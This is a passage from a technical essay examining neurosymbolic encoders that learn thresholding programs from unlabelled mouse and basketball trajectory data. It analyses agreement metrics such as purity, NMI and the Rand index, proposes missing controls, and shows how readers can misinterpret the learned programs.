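Another experiment in Zhan's thesis uses Boids, a simulation of animals moving in groups, with friendly agents that stay close together and unfriendly ones that keep their distance. The baseline neural models did not learn to distinguish the two behaviours when generating new movements. A model also trained on labels from hand-written programs reproduced the difference more closely. If a neurosymbolic encoder discovered friendliness in such data without labels, that would be stronger evidence for learning the program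 together with the network.

### Final position and force

The learned program also describes an effect of the planted factor rather than the factor itself. Final position indicates the direction of the force only because every path starts near (10, 10). If new paths started near (20, 20), those pushed left would finish around 10.4 on average, and the program would misclassify just over half of them as pushed right. A program based on the difference between final and starting position would work equally well for both starting points. A reader could correctly describe the learned program as "final position above 10", but would be wrong to conclude that it detects a push to the right wherever the path begins.

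*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a related problem in systems with the opposite arrangement, where experts provide the program and a network learns to recognise the program's symbols. Training rewards the network only for correct final answers, so it can learn wrong symbols that happen to produce them. In an example from CLEVR, a dataset of questions about images of simple objects, the trained network got the size of one object wrong. The final answer was still correct because the program did not use that object, so checking answers alone would have missed the error.

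With simulated data, the experimenter can also check the intermediate steps, because they know every quantity that went into a path. For the coin flips, they could compare the program's classes with the actual flips, both on paths like those in training and on paths with new starting points. The published plots are coloured by final position, the same quantity that the programs threshold, so they can't show the 1.4% of cases in which final position and the coin disagree.

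### Controls for a harder test

Removing the two ready-made functions from the DSL would be the most informative change. The general grammar could still express a program that selects the horizontal position, averages it over all frames and applies a threshold. By the calculation above, that program would misclassify only 2.8% of flips, so the task would remain feasible. But the algorithm would have to assemble the program itself, as it must with mice.

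Decoy features would make the choice harder. Some could be irrelevant, such as the starting position, and others could be slightly worse than the right one, such as the position halfway along the path. The search would then have to distinguish an error rate of 1.4% from one of 3.1% while the classes it imitates change from round to round. Repeating the experiment with many random seeds would show how often it selects a decoy.

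Biased coins would test the adversary's tendency to favor classes of equal size. Suppose only 10% of paths receive a push to the right. A threshold near 10 would still recover the flip, but one near 1.2 would divide the paths evenly by splitting the larger class. If the threshold is learned during training, its final value would show whether the algorithm recovers the planted factor or divides the paths evenly. Correlated coins would test whether the algorithm still learns a separate program for each factor when one flip largely predicts the other.

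The claim that the programs remove the factors from the neural remainder also needs a quantitative test. The evidence for it is that clusters disappear in a two-dimensional plot of a four-dimensional code. Even if all four dimensions were visible, the code could contain information about the factors without forming clusters. Suppose one coordinate follows a bell curve for each outcome of the coin, with the two centres two standard deviations apart. The combined distribution has a single peak, so the plot shows one cloud, yet a threshold halfway between the centres predicts the coin correctly for 84% of paths.

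A probe could test whether the four neural coordinates still contain the flips. The probe is a separate classifier, trained after the encoder is finished, that predicts each flip from those coordinates. If a capable probe does no better than 50% on new paths, there is little reason to think that they still contain the flip. The same probe applied to the code without programs would give a baseline near 100%. The probe should be larger than the adversary, which in this experiment was a network of size eight, because training discourages only information that the adversary can decode.

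No one appears to have published results from these controls on a neurosymbolic encoder, though the literature is small. Zhan's thesis repeats the original test with the same recipe and ready-made functions.

The most similar experiment, also in the thesis, tests noisy labels using handwritten thresholding programs. Zhan used these programs to label paths by style, such as whether a basketball player moves slowly or finishes near the basket. A network then learned to generate paths in a requested style, and Zhan measured its success by how often the program assigned the generated path to the requested class. To corrupt the labels, Zhan added four increasing levels of noise to the programs' scores before applying the thresholds.

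Success fell roughly in proportion to the share of labels that the noise changed, but by a smaller percentage. If the noise changed 10% of the labels, for instance, success fell by less than 10% of its original value. These results are medians over five random seeds, scored with the noise-free programs. They suggest that a model which generates paths from a thresholded class can tolerate some wrong classes, so an error rate of 1.4% should do little harm in the coin-flip simulation. The experiment did not test whether a search would find the right program, because the network received the programs ready-made.

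## Tests against human labels: mice and basketball players

For real recordings, human labels can stand in for the known factors of a simulation. Zhan and colleagues learned programs from unlabelled recordings of mice and basketball players, then measured how well the programs' classes agreed with human labels. High agreement would mean a program had found a division people already care about, but low agreement is harder to interpret because the encoder may have captured another property that varies just as much.

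### The recordings and their labels

*The Multi-Agent Behavior Dataset* (Sun, Wild and colleagues, 2021) presents the mouse recordings as a data set called CalMS21. In each experiment, a researcher places an unfamiliar white mouse, the intruder, in the home cage of a black male, the resident, and films the pair at 30 frames per second. Each labelled frame has one of four labels: "investigation" when the resident is in close contact with the intruder and actively sniffing it, "attack" when the resident bites or tussles with the intruder, "mount" when the resident mounts the intruder, and "other" for everything else.

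Zhan and colleagues tested their programs on 262,000 labelled paths, each 0.7 seconds long. One trained annotator supplied the test labels, and another would have placed some boundaries differently. Sun and colleagues warn that these behaviours have no agreed numerical definition, and that people trained in the same laboratory with the same written descriptions can disagree about what counts as an attack.

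The basketball data contain the positions of players in professional games, in sequences of 25 frames over eight seconds. Each example covers one team's five players and is labelled "offence" or "defence". The two labels are equally common because every sequence includes one example of each. Zhan and colleagues assembled the DSL without consulting a basketball expert. It contains functions for speed, acceleration, final position and distance to the basket, along with the maximum, minimum and average over players.

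### Three measures of agreement

The table below contains 100 invented paths, whose labels occur about as often as in the mouse data. One program sorts the paths into "apart" and "close". A second program, based on speed, then divides each class in half.

| Programs | Class | Other | Investigation | Mount | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | apart | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One | close | 10 | 26 | 8 | 4 |
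| Two | apart, slow | 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | apart, fast | 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | close, slow | 2 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Two | close, fast | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Purity is the share of paths whose label is the most common one in their class. With one program, it is (50 + 26)/100 = 0.76. Purity can't fall when a program splits a class. Suppose a class has a_j + b_j paths with label j, and the split sends a_j of them one way and b_j the other. Then

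$$\max_j\,(a_j+b_j)\;\le\;\max_j a_j+\max_j b_j$$

so the two new classes together match at least as many labels as the old one did. Putting every path in a class of its own would give a perfect purity of 1. (The formula that Zhan and colleagues print exchanges classes and labels. Their scores fit the usual definition, since random assignment scores about 0.6 on the mice, roughly the share of the commonest label, and the printed formula would give 0.5 or less.)

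Normalised mutual information (NMI) corrects for the number of classes. With U for the labels, V for the classes and H for entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is,

$$\text{NMI}=\frac{I(U;V)}{\sqrt{H(U)\,H(V)}}$$

NMI is 0 if the classes carry no information about the labels and 1 if they match the labels exactly. In the example, the classes carry 0.35 nats of information about the labels. The entropy is 0.99 nats for the labels and 0.69 nats for the two classes, so the NMI is 0.42.

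The Rand index is the share of pairs of paths that the classes and the labels both group together or both separate. One hundred paths form 4,950 pairs. With one program, the classes and the labels agree on 3,574 of them, for a Rand index of 0.72.

Adding the speed program raises the purity slightly, to 0.77, but lowers the NMI to 0.36 and the Rand index to 0.66. Speed may be a real factor of variation, but the annotator wasn't labelling it.

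### The best score for a two-way split

One binary program can't reproduce four labels, so its maximum NMI is below 1 and depends on how common each label is. *Automatic Synthesis of Diverse Weak Supervision Sources for Behavior Analysis* (Tseng, Sun and Yue, 2021) lists the shares in the labelled part of CalMS21 as 61.6% other, 27.6% investigation, 7.5% mount and 3.4% attack. The entropy of this label distribution is 0.963 nats.

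The best two-way split keeps every label whole. (Mutual information is convex in the way labels are distributed over the classes, and the square root of the class entropy is concave, so the maximum of their ratio lies at a split that cuts through no label.) For such a split, the label determines the class, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the classes. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{NMI}=\sqrt{\frac{H(V)}{H(U)}}$$

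Four labels can form two groups in seven ways. Separating "other" from the three interactions gives the highest score, √(0.666/0.963) ≈ 0.83. The label shares in the test recordings differ a little, so the true ceiling for the published scores may be a few hundredths higher or lower.

The same formula gives only 0.39 for a program that detects attacks perfectly, because attacks are rare. NMI therefore favours broad divisions over precise ones. A rough detector of social contact can score higher than the perfect attack detector, though a scientist studying aggression might prefer the attack detector.

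### Results on the mice

Zhan and colleagues compared their encoders with five neural baselines. The trajectory VAE (TVAE) is a VAE built from recurrent networks. Two variants add either a loss that encourages clusters or the stronger regularisation of a β-VAE. K-means then groups the codes from these three models around a small number of centres. VQ-TVAE replaces each code with the nearest entry in a learned list, which has four entries for the mice. JointVAE has discrete and continuous parts, like a neurosymbolic encoder, but a neural network computes both.

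The scores are medians over three runs, with standard deviations.

| Encoder | Purity | NMI | Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.597 | 0.000 | 0.536 |
| TVAE | 0.598 ± 0.002 | 0.089 ± 0.011 | 0.564 ± 0.001 |
| TVAE with clustering loss | 0.605 ± 0.001 | 0.118 ± 0.002 | 0.573 ± 0.001 |
| JointVAE | 0.597 ± 0.000 | 0.019 ± 0.003 | 0.537 ± 0.022 |
| VQ-TVAE | 0.601 ± 0.005 | 0.124 ± 0.004 | 0.588 ± 0.016 |
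| β-TVAE | 0.616 ± 0.001 | 0.115 ± 0.001 | 0.589 ± 0.001 |
| One program | 0.706 ± 0.026 | 0.423 ± 0.056 | 0.694 ± 0.035 |
| Two programs | 0.725 ± 0.017 | 0.320 ± 0.051 | 0.648 ± 0.019 |
| Three programs | 0.756 ± 0.088 | 0.314 ± 0.075 | 0.633 ± 0.030 |

One program reaches about half of the ceiling and more than three times the NMI of the best baseline, VQ-TVAE. There were only three runs, but the gap of 0.299 is over five times the larger standard deviation. The number of classes can't explain the gap either. VQ-TVAE has four classes and the program has two, which increases the denominator of VQ-TVAE's NMI. If two equal classes carried the same information about the labels as its four, its score would rise by a factor of √2, to about 0.18.

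The rise in purity from one program to three is less impressive, since extra splits can't lower purity. If the classes are equally large and the labels have the shares given above, the NMI scores imply that one, two and three programs provide about 0.35, 0.37 and 0.44 nats of information about the labels, out of 0.96. A second program that divided every class evenly and added no information about the labels would have lowered the NMI from 0.423 to 0.30, close to the observed 0.320. Zhan and colleagues conclude that two classes correspond best to the human labels, but that the further classes may still interest experts. When a neuroscientist examined the classes, the two-class split appeared to separate interaction from no interaction.

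The baselines' codes can hold information about behaviour despite their poor scores. *Task Programming* reports a more direct test, on mouse recordings from the same kind of experiment. A small classifier learned to predict the behaviour labels from the tracked body points, with and without the code of an ordinary TVAE. Adding the code raised the mean average precision (MAP) from 0.656 to 0.859. MAP ranks frames by the classifier's confidence in each behaviour and is higher when the true cases come first. Part of the gain arose because the code covers 21 frames and the body points only one, but the code evidently contains much of the information a classifier needs, in a form that K-means doesn't recover. The program put a behaviourally relevant distinction into its own coordinate.

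JointVAE, which also has a coordinate for a discrete class, had the lowest NMI. But besides lacking a program, it had 32 continuous coordinates instead of the neurosymbolic encoder's eight, and its objective had no adversary to discourage the continuous part from storing a copy of the class. A closer comparison would keep the neurosymbolic set-up but have a neural network compute the class. The learning algorithm produces such an encoder in its first round, before the search adds any symbolic rule. Zhan and colleagues don't report its score, so part of the advantage over JointVAE could come from the adversary or from having fewer continuous coordinates.

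The programs didn't make the VAE a better model of mouse movement. The evidence lower bound was 1,120 for the TVAE without programs and between 1,073 and 1,079 with them. Zhan and colleagues expected no improvement, because a program of limited depth restricts the encoder.

### Results on basketball

On basketball, Zhan and colleagues found much weaker agreement for every method.

| Encoder | Purity | NMI |
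|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| TVAE | 0.501 ± 0.049 | 0.001 ± 0.012 |
| TVAE with clustering loss | 0.501 ± 0.006 | 0.001 ± 0.001 |
| JointVAE | 0.560 ± 0.037 | 0.034 ± 0.020 |
| VQ-TVAE | 0.572 ± 0.042 | 0.016 ± 0.022 |
| β-TVAE | 0.565 ± 0.124 | 0.013 ± 0.140 |
| One program | 0.596 ± 0.039 | 0.027 ± 0.014 |
| Two programs | 0.561 ± 0.053 | 0.033 ± 0.020 |
| Three programs | 0.584 ± 0.007 | 0.022 ± 0.002 |

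One program has the highest median purity, but its lead over VQ-TVAE is smaller than the standard deviation of either. JointVAE has the highest median NMI, also by less than the spread. With two equally common labels, a purity of 0.596 means the program's classes match the labels on about 60% of the paths, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Over three runs, β-TVAE has a median NMI of only 0.013 but a surprisingly large standard deviation of 0.140. Because NMI cannot be negative, one run must have scored about 0.25 or more. In that run, a purely neural encoder separated offence from defence far better than the programs typically did. The median does not reflect this result, and such variation makes three runs an unreliable basis for comparing methods on this data set.

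Purity falls from 0.596 with one program to 0.561 with two. Splitting classes can't lower purity, so the two-program encoders can't all have kept the program from a one-program run and split its classes. The rows must come from separate runs whose first programs differed, and comparing them doesn't show what a second program adds to a given first one.

The programs may have captured the main factors of variation despite the low agreement. During a fast break, all ten players may be moving fast, whichever team they are on. A program that separated fast play from slow play could therefore help the decoder a great deal and still score near zero against these labels. Human labels test whether a program finds one particular factor, which an unsupervised encoder isn't trained to find.

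### Three experts, three languages

To see how much the results depend on the expert, Zhan and colleagues asked three behavioural researchers to independently choose features for the mouse DSL. The table gives the median scores. Some features measure how close the two mice are, such as the distances between body parts and the overlap between the animals' bounding boxes.

| Language | Features | Measures of closeness | Purity, one program | NMI, one program | NMI, two programs |
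|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSL 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.706 | 0.423 | 0.320 |
| DSL 2 | 10 | 6 | 0.689 | 0.364 | 0.359 |
| DSL 3 | 8 | 2 | 0.649 | 0.325 | 0.324 |

All three languages beat every neural baseline, so the main result doesn't depend on one researcher's choices. The order of the three languages means little, because the difference between DSL 1 and DSL 2 (0.059) is about the same as the standard deviation across repeated runs with DSL 1 alone (0.056).

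The three choices are not fully independent, because the experts all selected from the features of the Mouse Action Recognition System (MARS), software that tracks mice and recognises attack, mounting and investigation. All three lists include the distance from the resident's nose to the intruder's tail and the distance between the two noses, so the comparison varies only the other features.

### Did learning find the factor, or did the features contain it?

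The annotators' definitions already refer to closeness. An investigation requires close contact, and a mouse has to be near another to bite or mount it. A threshold on almost any distance between the animals should therefore separate many interactions from "other", which is the division with the highest possible NMI. If this explanation is right, most of the credit belongs to the experts who included distance in the DSL.

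Zhan and colleagues gave three neural baselines the experts' features as extra inputs. TVAE's NMI rose from 0.089 to 0.103, but VQ-TVAE's fell from 0.124 to 0.114 and β-TVAE's from 0.115 to 0.096. Access to the features is clearly not enough. A neural encoder can mix them with everything else in the recording, including where in the cage the mice are and which way they face, whereas a program in the DSL has to compute its class from a few named features. The experiment shows that this restriction matters, but not how much the search contributed once the restriction was in place.

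To help answer that, one could draw random programs from the same DSL, set each threshold so that half the paths fall on either side, and compute their NMI without training the VAE. A typical score near 0.4 would mean that learning had contributed almost nothing, while one near 0.1 would mean that the unsupervised objective had guided the search to the relevant features. A lucky draw is more likely in DSL 2, where two different features picked at random include at least one measure of closeness 87% of the time, compared with 46% in DSL 1 and DSL 3.

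The best single-feature threshold would provide an upper benchmark for the learned program. To find it, one would average each feature over the path and use the labels to choose the threshold with the highest NMI. If nose-to-tail distance alone reached 0.45, a learned program that scored 0.423 without seeing any labels would be close to the best simple rule, and any second feature in it would add little to the agreement. If the best threshold reached 0.7, the learned program would have missed a much better rule that its language could express.

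The paper reports neither control. Until someone runs them, the safest reading is that both explanations are partly right. The experts made a good division easy to express, and the algorithm selected one without labels, but it is unclear how much each contributed. This may not matter much to someone who only wants a readable division of mouse behaviour, but it matters for the claim that the method discovers factors, because in a new field nobody would know in advance which features to supply.

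### One learned program in place of ten written ones

Programs can also be judged by whether they help with another task. *Task Programming* uses programs to shape a neural code before any labels are available. For mice, experts wrote ten programs that compute quantities such as speed and facing angle, spending five to ten minutes on each. An encoder then learned from about 100 hours of unlabelled recordings to reconstruct each path, to preserve the programs' outputs in the reconstruction, and to give similar codes to paths on which a program's output falls in the same range. Finally, a small classifier learned to predict the behaviour labels from the encoder's codes and hand-designed features.

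Zhan and colleagues replaced the ten written programs with one their encoder had learned. On CalMS21, the classifier's error was about the same as with all ten, across different amounts of labelled data. This saves an expert roughly an hour or two of programming, although someone still has to choose the features of the DSL.

Controls in the earlier paper, *Task Programming*, make the result look less remarkable. The paper also tested a program that assigned each path to one of three classes at random. The table gives the average reduction in error relative to a classifier that used only the hand-designed features. The mouse figures come from the MARS recordings, which Sun and colleagues used as the model for the labelled part of CalMS21.

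| What shaped the code | Mice | Fruit flies |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 13.7% | 11.7% |
| One program with random output | 14.0% | 13.6% |
| Comparisons between paths, without programs | 14.3% | 16.1% |
| Best single expert program | 14.5% | 19.4% |
| All expert programs (10 for mice, 13 for flies) | 15.3% | 21.2% |

For mice, all ten written programs together improved on reconstruction alone by only 1.6 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of 1.8 for reconstruction alone. Programs made little difference to this task, so a single learned program could match the ten written ones.

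The test is informative because a badly chosen program can make the classifier worse. With all the labelled data, training on the intruder's facing angle alone gave a MAP of 0.843, compared with 0.869 for reconstruction only and 0.847 for a classifier with no learned code. The learned program avoided that failure. Fruit flies would have made a more demanding test, because expert programs nearly doubled the error reduction on fly data, but Zhan and colleagues tried their learned programs only on mice.

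### Programs learned from a few labels

Tseng and colleagues start from the opposite situation, in which a scientist already knows which behaviour to study and has labelled a small sample. Their system, AutoSWAP, uses NEAR to find programs that reproduce those labels, and rewards each new program for differing in structure from the earlier ones. In the main experiments it learns three programs, whose outputs become additional inputs to a neural classifier. A person then labels the frames for which the classifier's predictions are least certain, and the cycle repeats.

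The tests compared AutoSWAP with decision trees and small neural networks in the same role. On the CalMS21 mouse data, AutoSWAP matched the decision trees with about 30 times less labelled data. The reduction was about fourfold for fruit flies and twofold for basketball, where the task was to identify the player with the ball. With few labels, AutoSWAP also did better on the mice than the code from *Task Programming*, and combining the two improved results slightly further.

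When Tseng and colleagues scored the programs without the classifier, the programs did not always beat the decision trees and networks. Rewarding structural differences hardly changed the programs' own accuracy, but it made them more helpful to the classifier. In a related experiment, the programs labelled extra frames for a classifier to train on. For some amounts of mouse data, this classifier did better than one trained on the correct human labels for those frames.

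Fully supervised neural networks are the usual standard for classification on CalMS21. Sun and colleagues report a MAP of 0.856 for a convolutional network, 0.889 when it also received a code trained with expert programs, and 0.914 for the winner of a 2021 competition. These scores can't be compared directly with the neurosymbolic encoder's NMI of 0.423, because the networks learned from a large set of labels and the encoder was trained without any.

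Researchers have continued to use the data set mainly to test neural methods. *Learning Keypoints for Multi-Agent Behavior Analysis using Self-Supervision* (2024) uses it for a system that finds body points in video without human-marked examples. *MSGL-Transformer* (2026) tests a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the four behaviour labels and notes how unevenly the labels are distributed. The first paper addresses the step before the readable code, supplying the body points, and the second addresses the step after it, predicting the labels.

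### Usefulness and the name of a factor

A program can help a classifier without describing what the classifier uses. In *Task Programming*, the programs affect only the training of the encoder. The final classifier receives the encoder's neural code, which also contains much other information about the path, and hand-designed features that already include the quantities the programs compute. A lower error therefore doesn't show which of these the classifier relies on. Even random output, which describes nothing about the path, gave a small average gain.

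The most useful program also changed with the data set. For the MARS mice, the best single program measured the angle between the resident's head and body. For CRIM13, an older data set with the same three behaviours, it measured the distance between the noses. A simple explanation is that both quantities correlate with the behaviours, and small differences in the data determine which one helps more. If the most useful program identified the factor behind the behaviour, sniffing would have to depend on posture in one data set and on distance in the other.

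Agreement with labels has a similar weakness. Suppose one program tests whether the resident's nose is near the intruder's tail and another tests whether the boxes around the two mice overlap. If they assign 95% of the paths to the same classes, their NMI and their value to a classifier may be almost identical, even though they describe different things. To choose between them, an experimenter would have to look at the other 5% or film situations where the programs give different results, such as mice lying side by side with their noses far from each other's tails.

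## How a thresholding program is read, and where readings go wrong

One of the programs that Zhan and colleagues learned from the CalMS21 mouse recordings combines the resident's speed with the distance from its nose to the intruder's tail:

```
score = average over all frames of
        (-6.3 × speed - 8.3) × (0.04 × distance - 9.1)
class = A if score > -7, otherwise B
```

The letters A and B are arbitrary because the encoder learns its classes without names. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, lead to a different reading of the program than the one its large weight on speed might suggest to a quick reader, that it separates fast residents from slow ones.

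### Units come first

Zhan and colleagues give no units for speed or distance. The Neurosymbolic Tutorial's *Notebook 1*, teaching material that uses a small part of CalMS21, draws the tracked points in a frame of 1,024 by 570 pixels. Two points in that frame can be at most about 1,170 pixels apart.

The program makes sense if distance is measured in pixels. The second bracket changes sign at a distance of 227.5, which would be a little under a quarter of the frame's width. A distance of 227.5 centimetres would be longer than any mouse cage. The tutorial rescales its own features before use, but the program makes no sense with distances between 0 and 1, because the second bracket would stay close to −9.1, the score would never fall below 75, and every path would land in class A.

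The unit of speed is harder to infer, because the printed weights are compatible with pixels per frame, pixels per second or a rescaled number.

### Nearly a distance threshold

Suppose that speed and distance stay constant for all 21 frames. The score is then a single product, and it equals −7 when

$$\text{distance} = 227.5 + \frac{175}{6.3\times\text{speed} + 8.3}$$

If the resident is still, the boundary lies at 249 pixels. It lies at 239 at a speed of 1 and 230 at a speed of 10, and it approaches 227.5 as the speed grows. Whatever the unit of speed, the boundary stays within a strip 21 pixels wide. Paths with distances below the boundary are in class A. For steady motion, "the resident's nose is within about 240 pixels of the intruder's tail" therefore describes A well.

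Although the weight on speed is −6.3, more speed raises the score when the mice are close, because the second bracket is then negative. The sizes of the weights also don't show that speed matters more than distance, whose weight is only 0.04. The two features have different units, and moving a factor of ten from one bracket to the other gives (−63 × speed − 83) × (0.004 × distance − 0.91), which produces exactly the same score for every path.

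Speed matters when the motion changes during the path. Let w = 6.3 × speed + 8.3 for each frame, and let w̄ be the average of w over the path. Rearranging the program shows that a path is in class A exactly when

$$\frac{\text{average of } (w \times \text{distance})}{\bar{w}} \;<\; 227.5 + \frac{175}{\bar{w}}$$

The left side is an average distance in which fast frames count for more than slow ones. Speed therefore mainly determines which frames matter.

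A single frame can decide the class. Suppose the resident sits still for 20 frames at a distance of 200, and one more frame records a distance of 400 and a speed of 10. Each still frame adds about 9.1 to the sum and the other frame subtracts 492, so the average is −14.7. The program assigns the path to class B even though the mice were close in 20 of its 21 frames. Tracking software can produce such a frame by misplacing a nose, although a mouse can't cover 200 pixels in a thirtieth of a second.

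The weighting can also affect how ordinary behaviour is classified. Suppose the resident starts 320 pixels from the intruder's tail, runs towards it at 20 pixels per frame for seven frames, and then sits still at 180 pixels for the other fourteen. The plain average distance is 207 pixels, on the close side of every boundary above. If speed is in pixels per frame, each running frame counts 16 times as much as a still one, so the weighted average is 251 and the path falls in class B, with paths on which the mice stay apart. If speed is rescaled so that it reaches 1 during this run, a running frame counts only 1.8 times as much, so the weighted average is 217 and the same path falls in class A.

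The short reading "close or apart" holds for steady motion but may fail for approaches, which experimenters care about. Anyone with the recordings could measure how often it fails by replacing the program with a threshold on average distance and counting the paths that change class.

### A condition that never switches

The program for "sniffing" that Shah and colleagues learned from human labels has an if-then-else. It classifies each frame separately:

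```
if   0.0217 × distance - 0.2785 > 0
then 3.7426 + a weighted sum of four accelerations
else 1.822 - 0.2143 × distance
```

Because the constant in the else branch is large, they interpret the program to mean that the mice are sniffing if the distance between them is small. Otherwise, the mice are sniffing if the difference between their accelerations is small.

The printed numbers don't support this reading very well, even if the condition works as an ordinary switch. The program switches branches at a distance of 12.8, but the else branch becomes negative at 8.5. If a positive score means sniffing, the program classifies mice between 8.5 and 12.8 apart as not sniffing, but usually classifies mice more than 12.8 apart as sniffing, because the constant in the then branch is about twice the one in the else branch.

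The accelerations can't have the role described in the interpretation either. Their weights are −0.0007, 0.0055, 0.0051 and −0.0025. A weighted sum keeps rising as a feature with a positive weight rises, so it can't be highest when two accelerations are equal. The acceleration with the largest weight would have to reach −680 to cancel the constant of 3.7426 on its own.

The program doesn't run as an ordinary switch, though, because Shah and colleagues use the smooth version of the if-then-else. With c for the value of the condition and σ for the sigmoid, the program computes

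$$\sigma(\beta c)\times\text{then} \;+\; \big(1-\sigma(\beta c)\big)\times\text{else}$$

β sets how sharply the program switches from one branch to the other. Shah and colleagues used β = 1.0 for all their tasks. The following table compares the program at β = 1.0 with a hard switch when all accelerations are zero.

| Distance | Share of the then branch | Score at sharpness 1 | Score with a hard switch |
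|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 2.65 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.65 | −0.32 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 3.74 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 3.74 |
| 50 | 0.69 | −0.16 | 3.74 |
| 60 | 0.74 | −0.16 | 3.74 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 3.74 |

Between distances of 0 and 50, the share of the "then" branch moves only from 0.43 to 0.69. Both branches contribute to every score in that range, so "if the mice are close, then" misdescribes the calculation. The program behaves more like a single curve that falls with distance until about 55 and then rises.

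The stated interpretation is therefore right that closeness favours sniffing at short range, although this results from the blend of the two branches. Whether the interpretation is right at long range depends on facts that the paper omits. The task has two labels, but the printed program gives one score and no threshold. With a threshold of zero and no acceleration, the program would classify mice as sniffing at distances below 40 and above 73. Every threshold between 0 and 2.65 produces two such regions. The second region hardly matters if the recordings contain few distances above 73 in the program's units, but the paper doesn't give the range of distances.

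The paper also reverses the direction of β, describing the formula as approaching an ordinary if-then-else as β goes to zero. The formula approaches an if-then-else as β grows. At β = 0, the sigmoid is 1/2 for every input, so the program always takes the plain average of its two branches. At β = 10, the then branch's share would rise from 0.06 at distance 0 to more than 0.99 at distance 50. Training could have produced the same sharpness at β = 1 by making both numbers in the condition ten times larger, so the gentle blend is part of the learned program.

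A similar check applies to the basketball program, which predicts who has the ball. It multiplies two sums, each of which adds a weighted sum of the attacking players' coordinates to a weighted sum of the ball's coordinates. Shah and colleagues suggest that this can be read as the Euclidean distance between the players and the ball. But a squared distance in the plane is the sum of two squares, and no product of two weighted sums equals it. The distance between a player and the ball is zero only when they are at the same point, while the product is zero whenever either factor is, which happens along a line of ball positions. The program reached an accuracy of 0.905 and may well approximate a comparison of distances, but the distance reading comes from what a reader expects the program to calculate rather than from its formula.

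### Short programs and accurate programs

These misreadings came from programs with only two or three features. Programs are usually made easier to read by shortening them, and Shah and colleagues treat structural cost as a proxy for interpretability. But shorter programs can be less accurate. Their two other sniffing programs have an F1 of 0.22 at depth two and 0.46 at depth eight.

The short program is a poor detector, but it is useful as a warning because its text shows that it relies on where the mice are in the cage. An experimenter who read it could check whether something about the filming or the cage made sniffing more common in one corner.

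The longer program contains a position term as well:

```
position term
+ (if velocity term + distance term > 0
   then another velocity term
   else another distance term)
```

Shah and colleagues interpret this as a position bias combined with the velocity of the mice when they are close together and not moving fast, and with the distance between them otherwise, and describe it as more difficult to interpret. The position bias is now one of five terms, and the architecture alone doesn't show how much it contributes. The condition is also smooth, so the velocity and distance terms inside it both affect nearly every frame. A reader could find out how much the program relies on position by deleting that term and measuring the F1 again, which is much easier with a program than with a network.

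The NeurIPS reviewers of Shah and colleagues' paper disagreed about how much its programs prove about interpretability. One published review calls the programs easily interpretable, but also describes interpretability as underexplored and asks for examples from both ends of the trade-off between cost and accuracy. The meta-review points out that a model is not interpretable merely because it isn't a neural network, and that a large decision tree is no easier to understand than a deep network. It recommends evaluating interpretability directly. The paper's final version prints the two sniffing programs but includes no experiment with readers.

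### What a neuroscientist could name

In Zhan and colleagues' study, a neuroscientist recognised the two classes as interaction and no interaction. The same neuroscientist could also interpret the four classes that two programs produce, but found the eight classes from three programs hard to interpret.

This limit comes from combining programs, even if each one is short. The program at the start of this section contains five numbers, including its threshold, so three programs of that form contain fifteen. For each of the eight classes, the reader must also keep three conditions in mind at once, such as "close, turning and not facing the intruder". Some of these combinations may have no established name in behavioural research. An unnamed combination could still be useful as a newly discovered distinction, but an expert couldn't interpret it by recognition alone.

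The exercise involved one expert, so it can't show whether a second neuroscientist would have chosen the same names. Naming a class also doesn't require reading the program, since someone who watches clips from class A can recognise interaction without knowing that fast frames count for more than slow ones. Testing whether the program's text helps would require comparing experts who see the program with experts who see only the clips.

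### Programs fitted to nine annotators

*Interpreting Expert Annotation Differences in Animal Behavior* uses programs to study how people differ when they label the same videos, a question that suits programs better. Nine experts independently labelled ten ten-minute videos of interacting mice. NEAR then learned two programs for each expert, one to detect interaction and one to detect aggression.

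To classify a frame, a program looks at the five seconds before and after it. It selects a feature, such as speed, and takes a weighted sum of that feature over the window. The weights follow a curve called a Morlet filter:

$$\psi(x) = e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{s/w}\right)^2}\cos(wx)$$

Here x runs from −π to π across the window, and s and w are learned. The program can learn different values for the two halves of the window. A scientist reads the program by looking at the curve, which shows how much each moment contributes to the label.

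In an invented example with s = w = 2, the weight is 1 at the frame itself, 0.25 one second away and −0.37 two seconds away. Applied to speed, this filter gives a high score to a mouse that is moving faster now than it was two seconds earlier and will be two seconds later. It therefore detects short bursts of speed, and a mouse that runs steadily would score much lower than the word "speed" suggests. A reader can see this from the curve but not from the two parameters alone. The paper describes w as the width and s as the frequency, but in the formula only w affects the frequency, and both affect the width.

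The programs can combine two filters in what the paper calls a disjunction. In ordinary logic, "A or B" is true if either part is true, but these programs add the two filters' scores. If one filter scores 2 and the other scores −5, the total is −3 and the result is "no", although a reader relying on the ordinary meaning of "or" would expect "yes".

The combined programs had the highest mean F1 for detecting interaction. For aggression, they did about as well as a decision tree with a single threshold on one feature. That tree did better than a group of ten deeper ones, which suggests that the annotators' labels for aggression follow a simple rule. But the tree's feature was itself an average over time, and the researchers considered the tree's thresholds and values harder to interpret than the smooth curves. A convolutional network's weights looked like noisy versions of the same curves.

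Experts in the field helped design the language and found the filters interpretable, but this was a qualitative judgement. Nobody tested whether a person who had studied an annotator's filters could predict how that annotator would label a new clip. Such a test would be easy to run because the nine sets of labels already exist. It would also help distinguish whether the filters show what an annotator was paying attention to or only predict accurately when the annotator uses the label "aggression".

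### Experiments with formal rules

The closest controlled evidence about readers comes from research on signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about how quantities change over time. One such rule is "within ten seconds, the robot's distance to the flag falls below 2". Like a thresholding program, an STL rule compares measurements with numbers and combines the results over time. Engineers often recommend STL rules because people can supposedly check them.

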